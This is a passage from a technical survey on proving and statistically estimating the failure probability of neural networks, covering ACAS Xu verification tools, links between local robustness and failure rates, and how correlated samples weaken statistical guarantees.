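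Boetius and colleagues also bounded the failure probability of three ACAS Xu networks under uniformly distributed inputs. A network fails if it gives "clear of conflict" the highest score, making it the network's last choice, when the intruder is distant and much slower.

| Network | Exact value (time) | PV after 10 seconds | PV after 1 minute | PV after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,3 | 1.43% (8 h 46 min) | 0.17% to 2.92% | 0.61% to 2.26% | 1.12% to 1.75% |
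| 4,9 | 0.15% (12 h 21 min) | 0% to 3.31% | 0% to 1.55% | 0.08% to 0.29% |
| 5,8 | 2.20% (4 h 35 min) | 0.90% to 4.13% | 1.55% to 3.10% | 1.97% to 2.57% |

The exact values come from an earlier tool on more powerful hardware. PV ran on an old desktop computer without a graphics processor.

Sampling takes less than a second to give an interval about as wide as PV's after an hour. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), a million random inputs to an ACAS Xu network took 0.6 seconds. By Hoeffding's inequality, that many inputs determine the failure probability to within 0.33 percentage points, even at δ = 10⁻⁹. A tester who only wants the failure probability gains little from PV beyond removing a one-in-a-billion chance of error, and PV has a small error of its own because it does not account for rounding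 in its arithmetic. The main advantage of splitting is the map of safe and unsafe cells.

### Using samples to choose the cells

*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses random samples to decide where to cut cells, whereas halving them ignores where the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs runs. The input distribution must be Gaussian, and the cells, called "hulls", are aligned with it so that their probabilities are easy to calculate. For ACAS Xu, the method starts with 1,000 random samples. If these include both safe and unsafe points, it draws more, favouring those whose outputs are close to the safety limit. It then fits a regression tree, which groups points with similar outputs by asking yes-or-no questions about one input variable at a time. Each final group corresponds to a box, which CROWN tries to prove safe or unsafe. The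 method then repeats these steps with 100 new samples inside the most probable undecided box.

An unlucky sample can't make the result false, because the samples only determine where to cut. Poorly placed cuts produce boxes that CROWN cannot decide, which wastes time and leaves the interval wider.

On nine ACAS Xu networks, the hull method bounded the probability of safety within intervals 1.5 to 7.6 percentage points wide, taking 47 to 386 seconds. ProbStar, a tool that tracks sets of inputs through a ReLU network exactly, produced intervals 4.6 to 12 points wide in 145 to 747 seconds, but its upper limit was often tighter. For network 1,6, the hull method's interval was 0.985 to 1 and ProbStar's was 0.934 to 0.997. Both intervals are proven, so the true probability lies between 0.985 and 0.997.

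Basic branch and bound, which always halves the longest side, did not finish within two hours on any of the nine networks. This doesn't show that hulls are better than PV, because PV chooses its splits more carefully. The published intervals for the two methods aren't comparable either. The hull experiments used Gaussian inputs and stopped once every undecided cell was small, and the paper describes the ACAS Xu property as forbidding the lowest score for "clear of conflict" instead of the highest.

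Unlike ProbStar, the hull method also handles networks without ReLUs. On versions of the nine networks that use the smooth tanh function, its intervals were 1.4 to 7.8 points wide, compared with 1.6 to 23 points for basic branch and bound after up to 30 minutes.

Results were much weaker for a rocket-landing controller with nine inputs and five layers of 20 ReLUs. The four intervals were between 8 and 65 percentage points wide, though each took only 13 to 34 seconds to compute. The method stopped when no undecided cell had a probability above 0.001, so the run with the widest interval must have left at least 650 cells undecided.

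### Splitting on neurons instead of inputs

For the example network y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), splitting on the state of the ReLU works far better than splitting the inputs. The ReLU is inactive with probability 0.5, and then y is 0 and every input is safe. When it is active, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1, and the safe inputs are those with x₁ + x₂ between 1 and 1.4, which have probability 0.32. This single split gives the exact answer, 0.82, while three rounds of cutting squares left an interval 0.14 wide.

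*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) applies this idea to larger networks. In each branch, it fixes some ReLUs as active or inactive and bounds the others above and below with linear functions. The lower limit for a branch is the probability that an input meets all the branch's conditions and is safe even under the pessimistic functions. The upper limit uses the optimistic functions instead. The two limits are equal once no ReLU in the branch can change state. Because there are finitely many ReLUs, the search always ends.

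Wang and Tsiotras propose two rules for choosing the next ReLU. The first picks an undecided ReLU from the earliest possible layer, and the second picks the ReLU that should improve the output bounds most. The first generally did better on fully connected networks and the second on convolutional ones.

They added small Gaussian noise to each input and asked whether the classification stays correct with probability at least 0.95. The table shows how many problems each tool settled within two minutes. For BaB-prob, it gives the count for the better of the two rules.

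| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinearizeNN | 4 | 100% | 95% |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| SafeNLP (text) | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
| ReLUSplitter (MNIST digits) | 784 | 19% | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

PV's average times suggest that splitting the inputs barely helped on images. PV averaged 97.51 seconds on the MNIST problems. It ran for the full 120 seconds on the 81.25% of problems it failed to settle, which accounts for 97.5 seconds of that average. It therefore settled the others almost immediately, before it had time for much splitting. On ACAS Xu, the same calculation gives about 6.5 seconds per settled problem.

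Network size still limits BaB-prob. It settled all the problems for an MNIST network with two layers of 256 neurons, but only 57% for one with ten layers of 1,024. For the largest convolutional network, which classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, it settled 33%.

The probabilities are a more serious difficulty. Boetius and colleagues avoided splitting on neurons because the resulting regions are not boxes and their probabilities take a lot of computation. Wang and Tsiotras estimate these probabilities by random sampling, which brings back the error that this approach was supposed to remove. They report a statistical confidence above 1 − 10⁻⁴ on nearly all problems. Under the zero-failure rule, 185 noisy copies of an input, all classified correctly, would show with the same confidence that the failure probability is below 0.05. That test would often be inconclusive if the failure probability were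 close to 0.05, but it works on a network of any size. BaB-prob will offer a stronger guarantee than sampling only if it can calculate its branch probabilities without sampling.

### Why exact counting is hard

If every number has a limited number of digits, the input space is finite, and the failure probability under uniformly distributed inputs is the number of counterexamples divided by the number of inputs. Marzari and colleagues call the problem of counting the counterexamples #DNN-Verification and prove that it is #P-complete.

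An NP problem is to decide whether a solution exists, and the corresponding #P problem is to count the solutions. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, and #P-complete if it also belongs to #P. The standard #P-complete problem is counting the true-or-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula. The formula "a or b or c" is true for seven of the eight possible assignments. Finding one of the seven is easy, but no known method can count the satisfying assignments in a reasonable time when a formula has hundreds of variables and many such clauses. Marzari and colleagues show that the construction Katz and colleagues used to prove NP-completeness turns each satisfying assignment into exactly one counterexample. A fast way to count counterexamples would therefore also be a fast way to count satisfying assignments.

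Their exact method uses a verifier to check whether each cell contains an unsafe input and whether it contains a safe one. If a cell contains both, the method halves it. For networks with two inputs and two layers of 32 neurons, the method took three to four hours. With five or ten inputs, it did not finish within 24 hours.

CountingProVe, an approximate method, follows one random path through the splits. It repeatedly cuts the current cell in two, aiming for half the counterexamples on each side, and keeps one side by coin toss. After s cuts, the cell is small enough for an exact count, which the method multiplies by 2ˢ. Each remaining counterexample has a 1/2 chance of being kept at each cut, so the result is correct on average even if the cuts are badly unbalanced.

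To turn this estimate into a lower limit, the method divides it by 2^β, for a small positive β. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 2^β times its average with probability at most 2^(−β). The method repeats this t times and keeps the smallest result, which is too high only if all t results are too high. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, the chance of this is at most 2⁻⁷, or 0.8%. Counting safe inputs in the same way gives the upper limit. Marzari and colleagues claim 99% confidence for the interval, but each limit can fail with probability up to 0.8%, so the correct figure is 98.4%.

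CountingProVe took four hours to place the failure probability of an ACAS Xu network between 0.45% and 5.01%. Plain sampling on the same network, in the 0.6-second run above, estimated it at 0.75%, with a margin of 0.16 percentage points at δ = 0.01. The hardness result applies to exact counting, so it doesn't rule out estimating the proportion of failures from a random sample.

### Cells that are mostly safe

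ε-ProVe, which Marzari and colleagues introduced in their paper on enumerating safe regions, relaxes the requirement on each cell. (The ε in the name is the side of the smallest cell, not a failure probability.) The tool draws n random points in a cell and runs the network on each. It labels the cell safe if all the points are safe and unsafe if all are unsafe, and otherwise halves the cell and repeats. This is the zero-failure rule applied separately in each cell.

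Marzari and colleagues aim for cells that are at least 99.5% safe by volume, and calculate that n = 3,250 gives 99.9% confidence for up to 10,000 cells. A cell that is less than 99.5% safe passes with probability below 0.995³²⁵⁰, or about 8 in 10⁸. The chance of any false pass among 10,000 cells is then at most about 0.08%, so the calculation is correct. However, the 10,000 must include every cell tested, because a cell that the tool later splits could also have passed by luck. The experiments used n = 3,500, which is enough for about 41,000 tests at the same confidence.

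ε-ProVe is fast. For a network with two inputs, it labelled 78.5% of the space safe in 0.4 seconds, while the exact method took almost four hours to find the true figure of 79.1%. For a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, it labelled 64.7% safe in a minute, compared with an estimate of 67.6% from plain sampling. On an ACAS Xu network it took 27 seconds to find 2,462 cells covering 97.5% of the space. Up to 0.5% of that volume may be unsafe, so the guaranteed safe share is 97.0%.

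A second theorem gives a guarantee on how much of the true safe region the tool finds, but it does not apply to networks with many inputs. If the inputs range from 0 to 1 and the smallest cell has side w, the theorem requires wᵈ to exceed the permitted impurity, here 0.005. It also requires the safe region to consist of boxes at least 3w wide. With five inputs, w must be greater than 0.34, so these boxes would not fit inside the input space. The coverage figures above are therefore measurements that the theorem does not guarantee.

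Proof can also be competitive on speed. For the three ACAS Xu networks in the table above, Boetius and colleagues found that ε-ProVe took between 20 and 65 seconds to produce upper limits of 3.61%, 0.73% and 4.52% on the failure probability. Within 10 seconds, PV had proved tighter upper limits for the first and third networks. Overall, PV was both faster and tighter in 13 of the 36 comparisons.

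*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025) introduces RF-ProVe, which aims to find fewer, larger boxes than the thousands ε-ProVe often returns. RF-ProVe trains many shallow decision trees on 20,000 labelled inputs, takes the boxes that contain only safe points, and tests most of them with fresh samples. In a task where a controller steers an aircraft back into formation, it covered 90% of the safe region with 136 boxes in 66 seconds. ε-ProVe reached 85% with 4,929 boxes before it ran into memory problems. PREMAP, which proves every box safe, reached 79% with 1,002 boxes in 11 minutes.

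RF-ProVe's measured error was at most 0.3%, but its guarantee is weaker than the stated 99.9% confidence in an error below 0.5%. Its sample size, about 1,380 per box, gives that confidence for a single box, not the whole collection. The tool also accepts a box without a new test if enough training points fall inside it, even though the tree used those same points to form the box. The boxes may also overlap, so their union can have a higher error rate than any one of them. For example, two boxes that share 90% of their volume could each be 0.5% unsafe while their union is 0.9% unsafe.

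All the methods so far assume that the tester knows the input distribution exactly. A probability box, or p-box, instead sets an upper and a lower limit on the cumulative distribution function and allows any distribution between them. An earlier method passes whole sets of inputs through the network and obtains guaranteed but often very wide bounds. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation* (Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot, 2026) passes samples through the network instead, and proves error bounds that apply when the samples cover the p-box densely enough. Its method can be used alone or to show how much wider than necessary the earlier bounds are.

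### How many inputs each method can handle

Boetius and colleagues built a benchmark from US census data to find PV's limit. Its networks predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, using one layer of ten neurons and between one and eight inputs. PV checked the fairness criterion in under 30 minutes for seven inputs but needed more than an hour for eight, which allow 2.4 billion combinations of values. With four inputs, widening the layer to 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time, though the larger networks were no more accurate and may have had equally simple decision boundaries.

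| Method | Most inputs with a useful result | Where it struggled |
|---|---|---|
| Exact counting | 5, in 5 to 12 hours | 5, with a slower verifier |
| CountingProVe | 10, in 5 hours | Slower than sampling at any size |
| PV | 7, in under 30 minutes | 8 |
| Probabilistic hulls | 5, in minutes | 9 |
| BaB-prob | 3,072, with sampled probabilities | Deep or wide networks |
| ε-ProVe | 22, in a minute | Memory, when it needs thousands of cells |
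| RF-ProVe | 8 (a lunar lander), in a minute | Not tried on images |
| Probability boxes | 5 (ACAS Xu) | No larger case reported |

These limits depend on the property as well as the number of inputs. A verifier that can decide whether the property holds across the whole space at once needs no splitting, as TwoSafe showed on a network with 561 inputs. But when the boundary is complicated and depends on most of the inputs, current methods can prove upper and lower bounds on the probability only for networks with up to about five to nine inputs.

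## What local robustness and the overall failure rate imply about each other

When a network has too many inputs for a proof, the tester has to sample. Checking the neighbourhood of a sampled input often takes hundreds of times as much computation as running the network on it once. These checks are necessary if an attacker can alter the inputs. They may also reveal more about failures that occur without an attacker, depending on how the unsafe inputs are arranged.

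### Robust but wrong

Local robustness by itself guarantees nothing about correctness. A classifier that labels every image "cat" passes local robustness checks at every radius, but if ten classes are equally common, it is wrong 90% of the time.

This is difficult partly because "robust" has several meanings. Li and colleagues compare three definitions, which differ in what they require of every input x′ within distance r of x.

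| Meaning | Requirement for every x′ | Share of inputs that fail | Lowest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Same predicted class as x | At most error rate + boundary risk | 0 |
| Correct and stable | Predicted class is the true class of x | Error rate + boundary risk | Error rate |
| Accurate nearby | Predicted class is the true class of x′ | About error rate + boundary risk + true-boundary risk | Error rate |

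The boundary risk is the probability that the network classifies a random input correctly but would change its answer somewhere within distance r of it. For example, the CIFAR-10 network that Ladner and colleagues describe misclassifies 16.46% of test images. A verifier proved 66.04% of the images correct and stable and left 6.58% undecided, so the boundary risk is between 10.92% and 17.50%.

The true-boundary risk covers correctly classified inputs where the true class changes within r but the network's answer does not. Adding it gives only an approximation, which is good when the true boundary and the network's boundary rarely run close together. In a perfect classifier the two boundaries coincide, so the sum counts every input within r of the boundary as a failure even though the classifier makes no errors. Li and colleagues reduce this problem by sampling characters that should lie far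 from the true boundary.

### How an unsafe set grows

Let E be a fixed unsafe set with probability μ, and let E_r be the set of all inputs within distance r of E. If an exact check finds no unsafe input within r of x, then x is outside E_r. Since E_r contains E, any upper bound on the share of inputs that fail the check is also an upper bound on μ. Testing only whether the same inputs are themselves unsafe would give that bound too, so the local check adds information about μ only if E_r is guaranteed to have a higher probability than E.

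For standard Gaussian inputs, whose coordinates are independent with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a theorem known as the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

P(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r),

where r is a Euclidean distance. The slowest-growing sets are half-spaces, which consist of all inputs on one side of a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance a from the centre, the half-space has probability Φ(−a). Extending it by r moves the boundary closer to the centre and raises the probability to Φ(−a + r). Any other set of the same probability grows at least as much.

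If the failure rate μ is 0.1%, then Φ⁻¹(μ) is about −3.1, so at least half of all inputs lie within a distance of 3.1 of a failure. This is a small distance when inputs have 3,072 dimensions, as for CIFAR-10, because a typical Gaussian input then has length 55 and two random ones are about 78 apart. A network can therefore pass 999 in 1,000 plain tests even though at least half of its inputs are relatively close to a failure.

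The inequality also bounds the overall failure rate μ from the fraction of inputs that fail the robustness check. If at most 1% of inputs fail the check at r = 3, then Φ⁻¹(μ) + 3 is at most −2.33, so μ is at most Φ(−5.33), or about 5 in 10⁸. Under the zero-failure rule with δ = 0.01, 461 passed checks establish the 1% bound. Plain tests would need about 92 million passes to establish the same bound on μ.

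| Radius r | Bound on μ after 461 passed checks | Plain tests needed for the same bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 461 |
| 0.1 | 0.76% | about 600 |
| 1 | 0.044% | about 10,500 |
| 2 | 0.00076% | about 607,000 |
| 3 | 0.000005% | about 92 million |

The radius matters only relative to the spread of the inputs. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, r/σ replaces r in the formula. The argument also needs an exact robustness check, because an adversarial attack may fail to detect that an input is in E_r.

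### Why a change of class is different

The set E must be the same for every sampled input x, but in an ordinary robustness check it changes with x. An input that the network labels "dog" counts as a failure when x is a cat but not when x is a dog.

For such checks, isoperimetry limits how many inputs can pass. Suppose a classifier divides standard Gaussian inputs into two equally likely classes. The inputs of one class that lie more than r from the other have probability at most Φ(−r), so at most 2Φ(−r) of all inputs can pass. For r = 3, this bound is 0.27%, so at least 99.7% of inputs must fail even if every prediction is correct. No such classifier could meet the 1% condition in the example.

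The large gains in the table therefore apply to conditions such as "never advise 'clear of conflict' in this region", whose unsafe set is fixed. A classifier's errors also form a fixed set, but the tester must then use the "accurate nearby" meaning and know the true class of every x′.

### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied a problem where the true class is known everywhere, in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, also known as *Adversarial Spheres*. The classifier must tell whether a point is on a sphere of radius 1 or on a larger one of radius 1.3 with the same centre. An isoperimetric argument shows that the average distance from a random point on the inner sphere to the nearest error on it is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where μ is the error rate on that sphere and n is the number of dimensions.

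They trained a network with two layers of 1,000 ReLUs on 50 million points in 500 dimensions. The network made no errors on 20 million random points, half from each sphere. An attack that moved only along the inner sphere still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from its starting points. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

If the attack had found the nearest errors, an average distance of 0.18 would put μ below about 3 in 100,000. The attack started from 100 points, and passing 100 plain tests could only have put μ below 4.6% at δ = 0.01, so each local search would have been far more informative than a plain test. However, passing ten million plain tests on the inner sphere put μ below 5 in 10 million. This bound is about 60 times lower and doesn't depend on the quality of an attack.

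Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs, the largest with 29 million parameters. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the average distance was close to the theoretical maximum, so on this problem either quantity nearly determines the other. The maximum rises slowly as errors become rarer, from about 0.10 at an error rate of 1% to about 0.41 at 10⁻²⁰. One network with an estimated error rate of 10⁻²⁰ still had errors. The same design learned a perfect boundary when trained on unlimited data, so high dimension alone did not make errors inevitable.

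### Gaussian noise around one photograph

Photographs do not follow a Gaussian distribution, but copies of a single photograph with added Gaussian noise do. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) uses this to show that if a network misclassifies a share μ of the copies, with μ below one half, the median distance from a copy to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

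For σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, that limit is 0.23, while the noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 photograph are about 5.5 away from the original. To reach a median distance of 0.5, the network would have to misclassify fewer than 3 copies in 10 million. This helps explain why the networks Zhang and colleagues tested could withstand most random noise but not an attack.

Ford and colleagues compared this limit with the distances an attack found for five networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and most of the distances were close to the limit. By contrast, an adversarially trained MNIST network resisted small attacks better than an ordinary network but did no better in noise, so a tester can't assume that improving one kind of robustness will improve the other.

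### Growth in real image data

Testing a network on noisy copies of one photograph gives no information about how it handles other photographs. Across a whole dataset, the link between local robustness and the overall failure rate depends on how slowly an unsafe set of a given probability can grow as nearby inputs are added to it.

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for such sets directly. For CIFAR-10, they covered the densest groups of images with boxes and treated everything outside the boxes as the error set. This set contained 5.94% of test images, and 18.13% were either in it or could be moved into it by changing each colour value by up to 8/255.

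Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) searched among half-spaces instead, in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓₚ-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*. They found a set that grew only from 5.22% to 6.28%. This can happen, for example, with the set of all photographs in which one particular colour value is above some level. Extending this set by 8/255 adds only photographs in which that value is just below the level, no matter how many other values the attacker changes.

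Therefore, a tester who found that 6.28% of CIFAR-10 images failed the local check couldn't rule out a true failure rate of 5.22%. Further searches can only lower the estimate of the slowest growth, since an untried set might grow even more slowly.

A trained network is unlikely to fail on exactly that half-space, though. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, argue that realistic error sets contain many ambiguous images. They used labels from several people to give each CIFAR-10 test image an uncertainty score, from 0 if everyone chose the official label to 2 if everyone chose the same other label. The score averaged below 0.1 over all images but between 0.17 and 0.23 over those that leading robust networks misclassified. Among sets with an average score of at least 0.17, the slowest-growing one they found grew from 8% to about 18%, compared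 with about 10% without that restriction.

The last column of the table converts each result into the radius at which a half-space would grow by the same amount under a standard Gaussian distribution.

| CIFAR-10 error set, r = 8/255 | Before | After | Equivalent Gaussian radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-space (Prescott and colleagues) | 5.22% | 6.28% | 0.09 |
| Outside the boxes (Mahloujifar and colleagues) | 5.94% | 18.13% | 0.65 |
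| Ambiguous images (Zhang and Evans) | 8% | 18% | 0.49 |
| Errors of the best robust network in 2021 | 8% | 34% | 0.99 |

These radii are far below the radius of 3 in the worked example. 461 passed checks would be equivalent to about 590 plain tests if rarer sets grew as slowly as the half-space, and to about 10,000 if they grew like the trained network's errors. Neither extrapolation is proven, and the measured sets contain between 5% and 8% of images, while safety testing often concerns failures rarer than one in a thousand.

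Handwritten digits show a similar gap. Gilmer and colleagues constructed a half-space that contains 1% of MNIST images and lies an average distance of 6.59 from the rest of the data. For an ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance to the nearest error was only 1.3. Real networks have errors much closer to typical images than the geometry of the data requires. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, likewise concludes that the geometry of spheres alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

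In the most recent measurements, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*) estimated the volume that each class of images occupies at different resolutions. They found that this volume shrinks at least exponentially as the number of pixels grows. Theorems showing that adversarial examples are inevitable usually assume that each class is spread out more evenly. With the measured volumes, one such theorem gives a negative lower bound on the probability of an adversarial example, which places no constraint on that probability.

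Attacks nevertheless needed smaller changes per pixel at higher resolutions. For one adversarially trained network that classifies vegetable seeds, the mean squared change needed to attack 90% of images fell from 0.000667 at 64 × 64 pixels to 0.0000219 at 400 × 400. The total Euclidean distance rose slightly, from 2.9 to 3.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. The Gaussian formula also predicts a roughly constant distance as the number of input values grows, but Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

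### Lipschitz bounds

A Lipschitz bound, which limits how fast a function can change, can extend the Gaussian result to more realistic data. Suppose that a generator turns a standard Gaussian vector z into an image, and that the image never moves more than L times as far as z. If z is within r/L of a vector that produces an unsafe image, its own image is within r of that unsafe image. It follows that

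P(E_r) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r/L).

*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) states the general principle, which also covers non-Gaussian distributions. The result is less useful when L is large. With L = 30, a check at r = 3 is guaranteed to be only as informative as one at r = 0.1 in the Gaussian table, where 461 checks were equivalent to about 600 plain tests. The guarantee also applies only to images from the generator.

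The tester can bound the classifier as well. Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*, start from the definition of robustness for random pairs of close inputs, where k limits how fast the output may change. Their algorithm, PROLIP, examines one box of Gaussian vectors at a time:

1. Compute a box that contains every image the generator can produce from those vectors.
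2. Compute an upper bound on how fast the classifier's scores can change anywhere in that box of images.
3. If the bound is at most k, add the probability of the box of vectors to a running total.

In a box that passes the robustness check, running the network on one input x also determines the predicted class of nearby inputs. If the class predicted at x leads every other class by m, every input in the box within m/(√2 k) of x has the same predicted class. For example, a lead of 2 with k = 10 gives a radius of 0.14. This argument needs no assumption about how unsafe sets grow, because the bound rules out sudden changes between sampled inputs.

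The bound for one box does not limit the change between two inputs in different boxes, so a tester who wants the probability for random pairs must account for such pairs separately. Mangal and colleagues implemented the analysis of a single box and only sketched the search that would combine many boxes.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A direct test on real data would use networks whose failure rate is low but still measurable. If a network fails on one input in 100,000, ten million plain tests will find about 100 failures. The tester would also run an exact local check on a few hundred inputs at each of several radii, and apply Φ⁻¹ to the share that fail at each radius. For Gaussian inputs and a half-space failure region, these values lie on a straight line, and extending the line back to r = 0 gives Φ⁻¹(μ).

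If this extrapolation matched the failure rate found by counting failures for many networks and input distributions, testers could use local checks to estimate rates too low to measure by counting. Small controllers such as those of ACAS Xu would be a good place to start, because a program can decide whether an output is safe, whereas testing an image classifier on ten million photographs would require labeling them. Even consistent agreement would justify only an estimate, and a guarantee would require a proof that the unsafe set of the network under test cannot grow more slowly than some known rate.

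## How dependence among samples and among local conditions changes the guarantee

All the sample sizes so far are for independently sampled inputs. Real test data often consist of several versions of the same image or consecutive frames of a video, and a large sample of this kind can contain much less information than an independent sample of the same size. Dependence also arises between conditions checked on the same input and between certificates for different parts of the input space, but a tester can control its effects more easily in those two cases.

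### Several conditions on one input

Suppose a network has to meet k conditions, and each one holds with probability q on a random input. The probability that all k hold together is at least max(0, 1 − k(1 − q)) and at most q. The lower limit comes from the union bound and is reached when no input violates more than one condition, because the failure probabilities then add up. The upper limit is reached when the same inputs violate every condition. If the conditions are independent, the probability is qᵏ.

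| Conditions, each with q = 99.9% | Lowest | Product | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 90.0% | 90.5% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 36.8% | 99.9% |

The product of the conditions' individual probabilities is a safe underestimate of the probability that all of them hold, provided that meeting some conditions never makes another less likely to hold. This assumption is plausible when a few difficult inputs, such as dark images, cause most failures of every kind. It is false when failures exclude each other. For example, an ACAS Xu network gives one advisory at a time, so it can't wrongly advise both "strong left" and "strong right" on the same input.

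A tester can avoid the problem by checking all the conditions on each sampled input and counting the input as a failure if it violates any of them. If all 4,606 sampled inputs pass, the probability of violating at least one condition is below 0.1% at δ = 0.01, no matter how the conditions depend on each other. To get the same result by certifying 100 conditions separately and adding up the bounds, the tester would need about 921,000 inputs per condition.

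### Many certificates for one network

For a fixed network, each cell is either safe or unsafe, so the only randomness comes from sampling. Errors in the certificates are independent if the tester draws a separate sample for each cell, even when the cells are adjacent. But if several certificates use the same sample, one unlucky draw can make them all wrong.

If the tester divides δ among the certificates, the union bound limits the probability that any of them is wrong to δ, whether or not they are independent. For 100 certificates with ε = 0.001 and a total δ of 0.01, each certificate gets δ = 0.0001, which raises its sample size from 4,606 to 9,211. Knowing that the certificates were independent would reduce this by only five inputs. Even 10,000 certificates, a number that ε-ProVe can reach, need only 13,816 inputs each.

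The tester has to account for the error probability of every certificate. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) analyses an automatic braking system whose network detects obstacles. It divides the distance to the obstacle into bins and computes a confidence interval for the probability of detection in each. To keep the overall error probability within δ, it gives each interval an error probability of δ divided by the number of bins.

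*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) builds a similar model of a simulated car that estimates its position from images. Its algorithm divides the error probability among the 11 possible estimates in each state, but not among the roughly 1,000 states. The stated confidence is meant to apply to the whole model, but if the intervals for each state can fail with probability 5%, about 50 states could have a wrong interval. Dividing the error probability among the states as well would make the intervals about 1.6 times as wide.

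### Adding up the failure rates of cells

Some safety arguments need the overall failure rate, not just a list of safe cells. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, calculate it as

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_N p_N,

where wᵢ is the probability that an input falls in cell i, and pᵢ is the share of inputs in that cell that the network misclassifies. They estimate the weights by fitting a smooth density to existing data, and each pᵢ by running the network on random points in the cell. To calculate an error margin for p, they assume that all these estimates are independent, so that the variances of the N terms add up. They admit that the assumption is hard to justify in practice, but consider the result useful as a first approximation.

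The estimate of p doesn't depend on the cells being independent, because the average of a sum is always the sum of the averages, but the error margin does. In an example with two inputs and 62,500 cells, Zhao and colleagues estimate a failure rate of 0.4891%, with an upper limit of 0.4899% at 97.5% confidence. If the cells' errors all moved together, the standard deviation of the sum could be up to √62,500, or 250, times as large, which would raise the upper limit to about 0.69%.

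The assumption holds in part because the random points in different cells are independent by design, but the cells' weights are dependent because they all come from one fitted density. If the fit is too low in some region, it underestimates the weight of every cell there. A tester can measure this effect by resampling the data, refitting the density and recalculating the whole sum each time. Zhao and colleagues already resample and refit, but they use the results to calculate a separate variance for each cell.

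The cells can also share labelling errors. If a cell contains no labelled data, Zhao and colleagues treat the network's most common prediction there as the correct class. A network that is wrong throughout a region would therefore appear correct in every unlabelled cell in that region. This may explain why the network misclassified 1.8% of test points, nearly four times the supposed upper limit. Both figures estimate the same failure rate if the data are representative.

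### Copies of the same image

To get 989,534 inputs for CIFAR-10, Blohm and colleagues had to make about 99 noisy copies of each of the 10,000 photographs they had set aside. If one copy of a photograph has a small robust radius, the other copies of that photograph probably do too.

Suppose that a sample of n inputs contains m copies of each image, and that the results for any two copies of the same image have correlation c. The observed failure rate is then as precise as one from

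n / (1 + (m − 1)c)

independent inputs. This number is the effective sample size. For 990,000 inputs made from 10,000 images, it falls quickly as c increases:

| Correlation between copies | Effective sample size |
|---|---|
| 0 | 990,000 |
| 0.01 | 500,000 |
| 0.1 | about 91,700 |
| 0.5 | 19,800 |
| 1 | 10,000 |

A tester can estimate c by comparing how much results vary among copies of one image with how much they vary between images. This works poorly for rare failures because a sample may contain too few of them to show whether they cluster.

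Another guarantee doesn't depend on c. If the photographs are independent, keeping one copy of each leaves 10,000 independent inputs, to which the ε-net theorem applies. Putting the other copies back doesn't affect the guarantee, because an ε-net with extra points is still an ε-net. But with only 10,000 inputs, the guarantee weakens from ε = 0.0001 to ε = 0.0072, or about 0.0016 with the sharper argument for quadrants. With p_min = 0.01, the bound on the share of confident inputs that are fragile rises from 1% to 72%, or 16% with the sharper argument. Blohm and colleagues' results on test images suggest that the true share is much lower, but 10,000 photographs are too few to prove this with the theorem.

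Fresh noise also can't correct an unrepresentative set of images. Such a set may have caused the inconsistent MNIST runs that came from a single split of the data.

### Frames from the same drive

Consecutive video frames raise the same problem. Cleaveland and colleagues estimated their detection probabilities from 181,000 frames from only 500 simulated drives. A bin five metres wide contains about 4,300 frames, or nearly nine per drive. They computed their intervals as if all these frames were independent. If frames from the same drive and bin had a correlation of 0.5, the 4,300 frames would give about as much information as 900 independent frames, and the intervals would need to be about 2.2 times as wide.

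If each frame's result depends only on the result of the frame before it, with correlation c, the zero-failure rule requires 1/(1 − c) times as many frames. For c = 0.9, the requirement rises from 4,606 frames to about 46,000. Even this is too few if a condition such as fog affects a whole drive, because frames far apart are then also correlated.

The safest approach is to count each drive as one test. Cleaveland and colleagues did this to measure how often the braking system failed. The car crashed in 330 of 500 drives, which puts the crash probability between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence, whatever the correlation between frames. But a long drive then counts no more than a short one, and to show that fewer than one drive in 1,000 ends in a crash, the tester would need 4,606 drives without a crash.

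### Errors that repeat in a control loop

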